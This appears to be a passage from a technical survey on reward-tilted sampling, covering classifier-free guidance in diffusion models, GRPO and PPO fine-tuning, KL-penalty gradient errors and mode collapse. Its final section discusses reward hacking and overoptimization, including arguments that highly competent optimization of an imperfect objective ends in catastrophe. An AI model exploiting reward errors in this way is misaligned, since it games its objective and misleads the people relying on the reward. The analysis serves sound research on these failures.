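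Guided sampling with the same values avoids this problem. It starts with 0 about a third of the time, as the exact tilt does, and when it does, it almost always earns the full reward. Its mean reward is 0.67. The value function measures how much of the tilted distribution's weight is on completions of a partial string. That is the right quantity for sampling a branch at random, but the branch with more weight may not contain the best output. If the score were the highest reward still attainable from each partial string, a beam of width 1 would be enough to find the best output. Rohatgi and colleagues note that beam search does better than sampling in some other cases, so neither method is always better for maximizing reward.

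In this example, beam search diverges further from the reference model than the tilt does and earns less reward. If it breaks ties by a fixed rule, it always returns the same 20 bits, so its divergence is 13.9 nats, compared with 2.4 nats for the tilt. Requiring only that the first bit be 1 would earn the same reward as beam search with a divergence of 0.7 nats.

When search returns a single long text or selects at many steps, it generally ends up with a higher KL divergence from the base model than the tilted distribution with the same modest reward weight. Its expected reward is also higher than that distribution's if its scores are accurate and the intended tilt was mild. Its expected reward is lower when a probable bad output beats improbable good ones, when scoring errors decide the selections, or when the beam drops the best branch before the scores reflect its advantage.

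## Guidance weights in diffusion models

Image generators also have a steering weight, the guidance strength γ. It resembles the exponent of a tilted distribution, but standard samplers do not draw from that distribution and can tilt their samples too strongly or too weakly relative to it.

### From noise to a guided image

Developers train a diffusion model by adding Gaussian noise to images and having a neural network predict the clean image from the noisy one. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time. At each noise level t, the network's prediction is equivalent to the score, the gradient of log p_t(x), where p_t is the distribution of images with that much noise added. The two standard samplers are DDPM, which adds some fresh noise at every step, and DDIM, which adds none, so its starting noise determines the image. With exact scores and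 small steps, both reproduce the training distribution.

Sampling with the score for a prompt c, ∇log p_t(x|c), often gives incoherent images that do not follow the prompt. Classifier-free guidance therefore extrapolates from the prediction without the prompt to the prediction with it:

guided score = ∇log p_t(x) + γ · ( ∇log p_t(x|c) − ∇log p_t(x) )

At γ = 0 the prompt has no effect, and γ = 1 gives ordinary conditional sampling. *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh et al., 2025) reports a default of 7.5 for the image model Stable Diffusion XL.

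The guided score is the gradient of the log of p_t(x|c)^γ · p_t(x)^(1−γ). With no noise left, this product is the nominal target, which Bayes' rule turns into a familiar form:

p(x|c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ) ∝ p(x) · p(c|x)^γ

This is the tilt of the unconditional model with reward log p(c|x) and weight λ = γ.

### Why the sampler misses the target

To sample from a tilted distribution, a diffusion sampler needs the score of that distribution with noise added, as *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) explains. Guidance adds noise to p(x|c) and p(x) separately and then multiplies their powers, which gives a different distribution.

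*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) shows the difference with a one-dimensional example. Let p(x) and p(x|c) be normal distributions with mean 0 and variances 2 and 1. At γ = 3, the inverse variance of the target is 3/1 − 2/2 = 2, so its variance is 0.5. Adding noise of variance 1 raises that to 1.5. If the noise is instead added to p(x) and p(x|c) first, their variances become 3 and 2, the inverse variance of the product is 3/2 − 2/3 = 5/6, and its variance is 1.2. The guided score's pull toward 0 is therefore 25% too strong at this noise level. At a noise variance of 0.01, the error is under 1%.

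The exact score would use the average of p(c|x)^γ over the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. This average corresponds to the value function in the exact token-level rule. Guidance instead averages p(c|x) first and then raises the average to the power γ. Suppose that half the clean images that could have produced one noisy image fit the prompt with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, while for a second noisy image they all fit with probability 0.5. At γ = 3, guidance gives both noisy images the factor 0.5³ = 0.125. The exact factor for the first is (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2 = 0.365, almost three times as high.

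*Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues, 2025) expresses the missing term as a Rényi divergence of order γ between the conditional and unconditional models' distributions over possible clean images. The term pushes samples apart, so omitting it reduces diversity. The paper proves that the term vanishes as the noise goes to zero, so the loss occurs at medium and high noise, where the sampler determines the overall layout of the image.

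Methods that guide by other rewards without extra training usually follow the gradient of the reward at the model's current guess of the clean image. According to *Interacting particle guidance for sampling reward-tilted generative priors* (2026), this approximation also prevents them from sampling the reward-tilted distribution.

### Two samplers, two distributions

Bradley and Nakkiran solve their normal example exactly for both standard samplers. The target has variance 2/(γ + 1), DDPM's output has variance (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ − 1), and DDIM's has variance 2^(1−γ). (Their text describes DDPM's variance as about twice the target's at large γ, but the formulas give about half.)

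All three distributions are normal with mean 0, so each guided distribution is an exact tilt, but with the wrong weight. For DDIM, the equivalent weight is 2^γ − 1.

| | Variance, γ = 3 | Equivalent weight, γ = 3 | Variance, γ = 7.5 | Equivalent weight, γ = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal target | 0.50 | 3 | 0.235 | 7.5 |
| DDPM | 0.39 | 4.2 | 0.143 | 13 |
| DDIM | 0.25 | 7 | 0.011 | 180 |

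In a second example, the data form two equally common classes, centered at −3 and 3 with unit variance. The classes barely overlap, so p(c|x) is close to 0 or 1 almost everywhere and raising it to a power changes little. The target for the class at −3 is therefore nearly identical to that class for any γ. Both samplers nevertheless produced samples with a shifted mean, and DDIM's samples were also lopsided. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Bu, 2026) reports something similar for two overlapping clusters in two dimensions. At γ = 5, the guided samples were too tightly packed and some lay where the original data had low probability, while the target's mean moved only mildly.

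Bradley and Nakkiran acknowledge that the two samplers tend to behave alike in practice. In an experiment with three clusters, the samplers' outputs became more similar when the clusters overlapped more, which may partly explain this.

For deterministic samplers such as DDIM, Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive an exact formula for the output. It is the nominal target multiplied by

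exp( −½ γ(γ − 1) ∫ g(t)² · ‖∇log p_t(x_t|c) − ∇log p_t(x_t)‖² dt )

where x_t is the path that leads to the output x and g(t)² is the rate at which the training process adds noise. The factor penalizes outputs whose paths cross regions where the two predictions disagree. In the normal example at γ = 3, the target is proportional to exp(−x²) and the penalty works out to another exp(−x²). Their product has the variance of 0.25 that Bradley and Nakkiran found for DDIM.

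### A closed form for mixtures

The integral in this formula usually has to be computed numerically. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, a paper from November, find a family of cases with more explicit answers. Their conditional distribution is a mixture of normal components with means μ_k, weights π_k and a shared covariance Σ, all equally far from a center m. Their unconditional distribution is a single normal with mean m and the same covariance. With a deterministic sampler, the guided density is

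W(x) · Σ_k π_k · N( x; m + γ(μ_k − m), γΣ )

The sum is the original mixture with each component γ times as far from the center and with γ times the variance. The guided sampler moves points as an unguided sampler for this enlarged mixture would. The unguided sampler would start from noise with γ times the variance, but the guided one starts from ordinary noise, so it rarely draws the more extreme starting points. W corrects for this and is largest at the output that the sampler produces from zero noise, falling as the starting noise that produces x grows.

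In one dimension with two equally likely components of variance τ², W has an explicit form:

W(x) = √γ · exp( −½(γ − 1) · [Φ⁻¹(F(x))]² )

Here F is the cumulative distribution of the enlarged mixture and Φ is that of a standard normal. If the original components are at −3 and 3 with unit variance, the unconditional distribution is a standard normal, and γ = 3, then the enlarged mixture has components at ±9 with variance 3. W is about 1.73 near the center, 1.10 at x = 9, 0.54 at x = 10 and 0.16 at x = 11, so it trims the outer side of each component.

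The ratio p(x|c)/p(x) is proportional to cosh(3x), so the nominal target is proportional to exp(−x²/2) · cosh³(3x). Since cosh³(3x) = ¼cosh(9x) + ¾cosh(3x), this is a mixture of unit-variance components at ±9 and ±3. The pair at ±3 has a total probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶, so almost all of the probability is split equally between the components at 9 and −9.

| | Unguided | Guided, γ = 3 | Nominal target, γ = 3 |
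|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from center | 3.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Standard deviation within each cluster | 1 | 1.34 | 1 |
| Samples within 6 of the center | 99.9% | 7.2% | 0.1% |
| Samples more than 10 from the center | practically 0% | 6.2% | 15.9% |
| KL from the unguided distribution (nats) | 0 | 12.8 | 18.0 |

The guided density is higher than the target density within 8.25 of the center and lower beyond that. Guidance still moves the samples far from where an unguided model would put them, but the guided distribution is less extreme than the target. Its equivalent weight is 2.7. It is 0.11 nats from the tilt with that weight and 0.58 nats from the nominal target.

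At the same γ = 3, DDIM's equivalent weight in the normal example was 7. Jiang and Ma's penalty explains why the effects in the two examples are opposite. In both, the two predictions disagree more on paths farther from the center, so guidance suppresses distant outputs. The penalty therefore strengthens the steering in the normal example, where those outputs have low reward, and weakens it in the mixture, where they have high reward.

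The mixture also depends on an unusual unconditional distribution. If p(x) were the true average over all prompts, p(x|c)/p(x) could never exceed 1/p(c), so the target could not move out to ±9. Pfrommer and colleagues defend the choice because unconditional image models produce much worse images than conditional ones, and a single coarse normal may therefore describe the unconditional models better than a detailed mixture. They concede that the shared covariance is unrealistic, since unconditional images should vary more than conditional ones.

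### Tests on image models

Pfrommer and colleagues looked for both effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, in FLUX.2 Klein (a text-to-image model with 9 billion parameters) and in models they trained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. For each prompt or class and each γ, they generated 10,000 images from the same set of starting noises and assigned them to clusters found at γ = 1. As γ rose, the clusters moved away from the unconditional mean but showed no net movement along random directions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they defined each cluster's direction by where its mean was at γ = 12. They also found that strong guidance skewed the clusters inward, as W predicts.

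A more demanding test used prompts whose images split almost evenly between two versions at γ = 1, such as a subject facing left or right. The theory predicts that raising γ should favor the version that the sampler produces from zero noise. Zero noise gave badly distorted images, so the researchers used ordinary noise with the low frequencies, which set the layout, removed. With FLUX.2 Klein and 512 starting noises per prompt, the predicted version's share grew with γ, but the other version still appeared at γ = 12. That fits their proof that W falls off no faster than a normal density with covariance Σ for any γ. Their main chart shows the five prompts with the largest increases, so typical effects are smaller. None of these tests measures how far the images are from the nominal target.

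### Samplers that restore the target

Skreta and colleagues correct the stochastic sampler with the particle method described earlier, applied to images. At each step, a particle's log-weight grows by

½ γ(γ − 1) · σ_t² · ‖∇log p_t(x|c) − ∇log p_t(x)‖² · dt

where σ_t² is the rate of added noise. This is the expression in Jiang and Ma's penalty with the opposite sign, so resampling by weight favors the paths that guidance suppresses. With exact scores and small steps, the result approaches the nominal target as the number of particles grows.

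The experiment used Stable Diffusion XL and eight prompts, each describing two objects in two different colors. On GenEval, an automatic check of whether an image matches its prompt, the corrected sampler scored 0.27 at γ = 5.5 and ordinary guidance scored 0.16 at γ = 7.5. The corrected sampler ran 64 particles for every image it returned, so the extra computation may explain part of the gain. The weights also varied so much that all the images in a batch were nearly identical. A version that shrinks the weights and resamples only during part of the process produced varied images and scored 0.28, but it is no longer designed to sample from the exact target distribution.

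Moufad and colleagues avoid particles by using guidance only at low noise, where it is nearly correct. Their sampler draws an image with little or no guidance, adds a modest amount of noise, removes it with strong guidance, and repeats. In the normal example, they prove that the remaining error in the variance shrinks with the square of the added noise level, but less noise also slows progress toward the target. On ImageNet, with the larger of two models, the method lowered FID from 1.81 to 1.48, while restricting ordinary guidance to a middle range of noise levels gave 1.50. FID measures how far the generated images, as a group, are from real ones, so a low FID does not show that a sampler matches a tilt with γ above 1.

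Chen and colleagues keep the ordinary sampler but let γ vary with the noise level. They choose the schedule that minimizes the KL divergence of the sampler's output from a tilt with a fixed weight λ. This divergence is the regret defined earlier, apart from the factor β. They can use the scores along the sampling path to estimate the part that depends on the schedule, without knowing the output's density. On ImageNet and on captioned photographs, the learned schedules matched or improved on the trade-offs of constant guidance. However, a schedule can bring the sampler closer to the target without reaching it.

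Another approach follows from Bradley and Nakkiran's analysis of DDPM. They prove that, with very small steps, guided DDPM alternates between a DDIM step for the plain conditional distribution and a step of Langevin dynamics, a random walk. The walk follows the score of the noised product with exponent 2γ − 1, which is 5 when γ = 3. A sampler that used γ itself as the exponent and took many Langevin steps at each noise level should come close to the nominal target. In their trials with Stable Diffusion XL, taking more Langevin steps at the same γ improved the images and also appeared to strengthen the guidance.

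## Reinforcement learning fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning moves the computation for steering into training, so one ordinary draw from the trained model gives a steered output. With a KL penalty of strength β, training maximizes the objective J from the first section, whose only optimum is the tilted distribution with λ = 1/β.

During training, the model writes outputs, and the algorithm raises the probability of those whose penalized reward is above average and lowers the rest. If π is the model in training, the penalized reward of an output y is

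r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

When π equals the tilted distribution, this expression equals β log Z for every output, so no output is better than average and the expected update is zero.

An early measurement suggests that trained models don't reach this point. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm) and compared them with best-of-n on the same reward. At equal average reward, human raters found the summaries about equally good, but the PPO model had a higher KL divergence from the reference model. Their appendix doesn't give the size of the gap, but the true gap is at least as large as the one they measured, because they computed the divergence of best-of-n with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which can only overstate it.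 Since the two samplers had equal average reward, they also share an equivalent tilt, and the PPO model was further from it than best-of-n was.

For a 0/1 reward, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) gives a formula that shows where such extra divergence comes from. If training raises the success rate from p to q, the KL divergence from the reference model is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + q · KL₊ + (1 − q) · KL₋

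where KL₊ measures how much training rearranged the successful outputs among themselves, and KL₋ does the same for the failures. The exact tilt has only the first two terms. Going from 10% to 90% success requires 1.76 nats, so if a trained model measures 10 nats at that success rate, the other 8.2 come from rearranging outputs that have the same reward.

### What GRPO converges to

Some algorithms would miss the tilt even with unlimited training, because they optimize something else. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, draws a group of outputs for each prompt and replaces each reward with an advantage:

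A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

It then subtracts β times the following penalty, averaged over the group:

π_ref(y)/π(y) − log( π_ref(y)/π(y) ) − 1

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, solve for the stationary distribution, the one at which GRPO's updates stop. It satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − A(y)/β)

where A(y) is the average advantage of y when the rest of its group comes from π. (Their version also subtracts the mean advantage, which is zero because the advantages in a group cancel.) This is a reciprocal where the tilt has an exponential, and it treats poor outputs far more gently. At β = 0.04, an output with an advantage of −1 keeps 1/26 of its reference probability. An exponential with the same advantage and β would divide its probability by e^25, or 72 billion, relative to an output of average reward.

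The reciprocal comes from the gradient of the penalty. Vojnovic and Yun show that at a stationary point this gradient matches that of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence with its arguments reversed. That divergence goes to infinity as π's probability for any output of the reference model goes to zero, so the penalty keeps low-reward outputs from losing all their probability.

Dividing by the standard deviation σ has the opposite effect. In large groups, it is equivalent to replacing β with βσ. As the rewards of the model's outputs become more similar, σ shrinks, and so does the effective penalty. The effective penalty therefore differs between prompts and changes during training, even though β is fixed.

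For a 0/1 reward and large groups, the stationary success rate has a closed form:

q = [ 1 + 2β²p + √(1 + 4β²p(1 − p)) ] / ( 2(1 + β²) )

In 2025, Vojnovic and Yun reported a default of β = 0.04 in TRL, Hugging Face's training library. This corresponds to a tilt with λ = 25.

| Reference model's success rate | Failure rate, tilt | Failure rate, GRPO | GRPO's equivalent weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 8 billion | 0.13% | 8.8 |
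| 0.1% | 1 in 72 million | 0.16% | 13.3 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 72,000 | 0.16% | 20.3 |
| 1 in a trillion | 93% | 0.16% | 34.1 |

GRPO's failure rate never exceeds β²/(1 + β²), which is 0.16% at β = 0.04, however rare success was at the start. GRPO therefore raises the success rate less than the tilt with the same β on ordinary prompts, but more on nearly impossible ones. Which method raises it more also depends on β. With a starting success rate of p = 10% and β = 1, GRPO succeeds 59% of the time and the tilt 23%.

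At β = 0.04 and p = 10%, the reversed penalty and standardization nearly cancel in their effect on GRPO's success rate. With the reversed penalty alone, GRPO would succeed 96.4% of the time, and adding standardization raises this to 99.87%. With groups of two, however, the standardized version also reaches only 96.4%, an equivalent weight of 5.5.

GRPO's stationary distribution in these examples is still an exact tilt, but with a weight that nobody chose, as with best-of-n on a 0/1 reward. With three or more reward levels, it is generally not a tilt on the reward at any weight.

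The analysis leaves out GRPO's clipping rule, which limits the size of each update, and treats an output as a single unit. It also does not cover whether training reaches the stationary point. On that question, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that if each round of GRPO fully optimizes its objective, the success rate converges under mild assumptions to a fixed point above the reference model's rate.

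### Correct estimates with wrong gradients

GRPO's penalty has the wrong gradient because of a common programming shortcut. There are too many possible outputs to sum over, so training software estimates the KL divergence from samples. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), InstructGPT used the log ratio, log(π/π_ref), as its estimate, and DeepSeekMath used the expression in GRPO's penalty. On samples from the current model, both estimates average to the true KL divergence, but DeepSeekMath's is never negative and usually varies less.

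Training needs the gradient of the divergence, however, and that has two parts. A change in the parameters alters the estimate for each given output, and it also alters how often the model writes that output. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that software which simply differentiates the estimate captures only the first part. For the log ratio, this part averages to

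Σ_y π(y) · ∇log π(y) = ∇ Σ_y π(y) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to one. A designer can then set β to any value and get no penalty at all, only extra noise. For the second estimate, the result is the reversed divergence that Vojnovic and Yun found.

Tang and Munos call this second effect incidental. The term π_ref/π − 1 averages to zero and is in the estimate only to reduce noise. Multiplying it by any constant leaves the estimated divergence correct but scales the penalty's strength by that constant. In their small numerical experiments, training with this penalty settled on the reciprocal distribution and stayed well away from the tilt. Training with a correct gradient approached the tilt more closely as the number of samples grew.

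Applying the method to language models introduces another error. Software usually computes the penalty token by token, and this loss ignores how each token changes the divergence of later tokens. Tang and Munos find that the gradient from GRPO's estimate is not the gradient of any standard divergence between complete outputs. The closed form above is therefore only a guide to what GRPO does on long texts.

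One simple method is correct. If the software subtracts β times the log ratio from the reward and treats it as a plain number, the gradient is right on average. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared this method with three others by training models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems:

| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Differentiated as part of the loss |
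|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | Correct gradient, stable | No average effect, often unstable |
| GRPO's estimate | Wrong gradient, training collapsed | Wrong gradient, stable |

At β = 0.05, the correct method had higher test accuracy than GRPO's. The average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on other sciences for one model, and 16% and 4% for the other. These gains are a good reason to use the correct method, but accuracy doesn't measure distance from the tilted distribution. Under both stable methods, a lower β gave higher accuracy, so a designer who tunes β for accuracy will tend to weaken the penalty.

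The correct method also stops being exact when the samples come from an outdated copy of the model, which large training runs often use to save time.

### Rewards that training never finds

Even with the right objective and gradient, a model can learn only from the outputs it samples. If it solves a problem once in a thousand tries, 98.4% of groups of 16 contain no solution. Every output in such a group has the same reward, so all the advantages are zero and the reward has no effect on the update. If it succeeds once in a million tries, 100,000 samples from the same prompt have only a 9.5% chance of including a solution. GRPO's 99.84% success rate on one-in-a-trillion problems therefore follows from the equations, but no training run would reach it.

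Learning is also slow when success is merely uncommon. Suppose that one adjustable parameter sets the log-odds of success and that training follows the exact gradient of the success rate p, without a penalty. Then p grows at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)², so reaching 50% takes 76 times as long from 0.1% as from 10%.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general lower bound on training time. Let v be the variance of the reward under the initial model, averaged over the training prompts. The training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as v^(−1/3). If the variance falls by a factor of a million, this bound rises by a factor of 100. The theorem covers training with a KL penalty and assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It applies to both the proxy reward and the true reward.

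A reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still work poorly for training if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs that the language model is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that training on such a reward can be arbitrarily slow compared with training on one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gets one useful comparison right by a wide margin. The proof assumes a simplified model with a separate parameter for each output. In their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, a proxy reward with higher variance sometimes led to better results than the true reward.

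Best-of-n can't fail in this way because it uses only the reward's ranking of the draws. With a perfectly accurate reward, it always returns the truly best draw, and no other reward can improve on that. A reward model that works well under best-of-n may therefore work poorly for training, and vice versa.

Slow learning usually leaves a model with a lower equivalent weight than the nominal one. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, remark that developers rarely train models to convergence, so the models typically stay close to where they started. If an idealized learner changes each output's log-probability at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average reward, then training for time t without any penalty produces exactly the tilt with λ = t. Ordinary training doesn't follow this path exactly,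 but the length of the run still implicitly affects the equivalent weight.

### When the reference moves

A penalty limits departure only from the model it refers to, and developers sometimes replace that model during training. Suppose each round reaches its optimum and the result becomes the reference for the next. The first round multiplies the original probabilities by exp(r/β), and so does every later one. After k rounds the model is

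π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(k r(y)/β)

which is the tilt for a penalty of β/k. Ten rounds at β = 1 give the same model as one round at β = 0.1.

Repeated selection compounds in the same way. On the percentile scale, best-of-2 turns the cumulative distribution u into u². If a model learns to reproduce that distribution perfectly and the developer applies best-of-2 again, the result is u⁴. Ten rounds give u^1024, which is the distribution of best-of-1024.

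The table shows the KL divergence in nats when each round measures only the distance from its own reference.

| Procedure | Each round | Start to finish, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt on percentiles, β = 1 | at most 0.04 | 1.30 |
| Tilt on normal rewards with standard deviation 0.5, β = 1 | 0.125 | 12.5 |
| Best-of-2, learned perfectly | 0.19 | 5.93 |

Adding up the KL divergences of the individual rounds doesn't give the total either. The ten rounds of best-of-2 add up to 1.93 nats, a third of the true figure. For small steps in the same direction, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so ten steps can produce a hundred times the divergence of one, and with normal rewards they produce exactly a hundred times as much.

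Iteration also avoids the exponential growth in samples that limits best-of-n. Each round needs two draws per training example, while best-of-1024 needs 1,024, because each model starts from what the last one learned. The maximum amplification doubles with each round, so ten rounds can raise the probability of a class of outputs from one in a million to about one in a thousand. Training on a finite sample won't reproduce the selected distribution perfectly, and the errors carry over into the next round.

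Shah and colleagues mention that regularly resetting the reference can close the performance gap between training with and without a KL penalty. The arithmetic above suggests that this happens because frequent resets remove most of the penalty. Measuring how far such a model has moved requires keeping the original for comparison.

The clipping rule in PPO and GRPO is designed to discourage large changes relative to the copy of the model that generated the current batch. That copy is only a few updates old, so small changes can compound over training. An output whose probability rises by 20% in each of 100 updates ends up 83 million times as likely as before.

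### Training without a penalty

Methods for training reasoning models differ on whether to keep the penalty. The original GRPO includes one. Two later methods, DAPO and GSPO, drop it so that the model can learn more, according to *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) cites other researchers who consider the penalty needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. However, Shah and colleagues found that a penalty stabilized some otherwise unstable runs that trained on outdated samples.

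Without a KL penalty, a 0/1 reward has no unique optimum. Dymetman points out that a model that always returns the same correct answer scores as well as one that keeps the full variety of correct answers. As β shrinks toward zero, the tilted distribution approaches one particular optimum, the reference model conditioned on success. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only 2.3 nats if the original success rate is 10%. At β = 0, a model that always returns the same long correct answer is also optimal, though it can be more than 100 nats from the reference model.

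A very small penalty may not prevent the collapse either, because a real model can't represent every distribution. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of them correct. One candidate model is correct 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers almost in their original proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. Between these two, the objective J favors the varied model when β is above about 0.064 and the concentrated one at lower values, including the common setting of 0.04.

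*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the expected-reward objective itself causes mode collapse, and that the KL term only counteracts it and needs careful tuning to do so. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that the objective no longer favors outcomes because they are already common.

Measurements of trained models do show a loss of variety. Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Dymetman cites several studies in which training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at large k, sometimes below that of the original model. For example, suppose a model solves half its problems 50% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. If training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%, pass@1 rises from 26% to 48%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%. An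 exact tilt on correctness can't cause such a decline. For any positive λ, it raises the success rate on every prompt that the reference model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so it raises pass@k for every k.

However, these tests usually use new problems, on which training never applied the reward. The evidence is also mixed. Tomihari and Sato cite one study in which a model trained with prolonged reinforcement learning beat the original model even when both were given many attempts, and another that found that GRPO preferentially reinforces outputs that were already probable.

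Keeping the KL penalty doesn't guarantee variety. Nicolicioiu and colleagues used one in every run when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to find paths through graphs with several kinds of correct route, some shorter than others. Over 64 attempts per graph, the GRPO model used relatively few kinds of route, and an extra reward for differing from the rest of the group increased the number significantly. The exact tilt would have kept the correct routes in their original proportions, so they attribute this kind of narrowing to the optimization rather than its target.

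### Whether training stays close on its own

One argument for training without a KL penalty is that the model stays close to the original in practice anyway. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions near the original model because it learns from the model's own outputs, whereas supervised fine-tuning imitates outside examples that may be very unlike anything the model would write. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a larger model on a robot task, with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty. Performance on unrelated tasks stayed almost unchanged under reinforcement learning, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing older abilities.

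They also found that the KL divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with handwritten digits, but 71% for the language models. The online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeats the 96% figure.

Their theorem supports the argument for 0/1 rewards. Under certain conditions, training without a penalty converges to the always-correct model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. If the model can represent every distribution, this is the reference model conditioned on success, which is also the limit of the tilted distribution as β goes to zero.

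However, even the closest optimum may be far from the original model, with a divergence of 13.8 nats if that model succeeded once in a million tries. The theorem also doesn't cover graded rewards, where an unpenalized optimum produces only the top-scoring outputs and could produce just a single text.

The theorem assumes that the available models form a convex set, which neural networks generally don't, and it doesn't account for sampling noise. If two answers are equally good and equally likely, and each round fits the model perfectly to 100 of its own samples, the answers' shares drift at random. One answer disappears permanently after about 140 rounds on average. A KL penalty would pull the shares back toward their original values.

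An experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues indicates that reinforcement learning does not quite find the closest solution. In the digit task, any digit of the right parity was acceptable, so they could calculate which correct labels required the least divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Together, the experiments show that reinforcement learning stays closer than ordinary supervised training, which is a weaker claim than staying close to the tilt. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

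Luo and colleagues dispute the broader conclusion that reinforcement learning resists forgetting. They argue that earlier tests relied on old datasets, which the models may have seen before, or on narrow tasks. They trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. Reinforcement learning still caused severe forgetting. Adding GRPO's KL penalty didn't prevent it and made the new tasks harder to learn.

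Their explanation is that the penalty applies only to prompts from the current task, while forgetting depends on how the model changes on prompts from earlier tasks. They prove that if the old model has a KL divergence of K nats from the new one on an earlier task's prompts, the average reward on that task can change by at most √(K/2) times the reward's range. At 0.02 nats the limit is 10% of the range, and from 2 nats upward it is at least the full range, so the bound is uninformative. A low divergence on the training prompts is weak evidence that K is low unless the two sets of prompts are similar.

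## Whether a small weight protects against an imperfect reward

Designers often hope to avoid overoptimization with a moderate weight, large enough to improve the outputs but too small to do much harm. The argument for such a middle setting has three premises:

- The sampler steers as strongly as the chosen weight implies, and no more.
- A small weight keeps the sampler close to the reference model.
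- A sampler that stays close to the reference model cannot exploit the reward's errors very much.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the usual reason for the last premise. A reward model learned from the initial model's outputs should be accurate near that model. A KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the initial one, but also limits how much it can learn.

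Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue on theoretical grounds in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a useful middle setting exists. In their model, an agent pursues a fixed, imperfect objective in a complex environment. Random or simple behavior is safe and extremely competent optimization tends to end in catastrophe, but limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. Their result is about capability rather than λ, and it doesn't specify where the middle lies.

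### From the stated weight to the actual departure

Most of the samplers in the earlier sections apply a weight that is higher or lower than the stated one. In earlier examples, expected-reward guidance with a stated weight of 10 was equivalent to a weight of 2.3, and DDIM with a stated weight of 3 was equivalent to a weight of 7. Updating the reference model between training rounds multiplies the weight by the number of rounds. Accept-reject sampling with a correct bound on the reward applies the stated weight, and best-of-Poisson nearly does on the percentile scale.

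If the sampler is an exact tilt and the reward has a known range R, a small weight does limit the departure. The derivative of the tilt's KL divergence with respect to λ is λ times the variance of the reward under the tilt. That variance is at most R²/4, so

KL(π_λ‖π_ref) ≤ (λR)²/8

At λR = 1, the divergence is at most 0.125 nats, and no output becomes more than 2.7 times as likely. At λR = 5, the limits are 3.1 nats and a factor of 148.

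A reward without a fixed range has no such guarantee. If very high scores are common enough, the average of exp(λr) is infinite for every positive λ, and the tilted distribution does not exist. A real model with finitely many outputs always has a tilted distribution, but a few extreme scores may determine it even when λ is small.

As with quantilizers, closeness to the reference model helps only if that model is safe. Cohen and colleagues consider a developer who wants to stay close to a trusted policy but has only a learned imitation of it. A Bayesian imitator gives some probability to actions the trusted policy would never take, because it cannot yet rule them out. A KL limit relative to the imitator is therefore weaker than one relative to the trusted policy. They propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives an action low probability if any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the trusted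 policy does, and prove that a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the trusted policy. However, there may be no policy close to the pessimistic imitator, in which case the system has to ask a person for help.

### How true reward rises and falls with KL

The classic measurements of overoptimization date from 2022. Gao and colleagues let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judges, so that they could measure the true reward as often as they liked. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, and then optimized a language model against each proxy using best-of-n or PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. With d = √KL, these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

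best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

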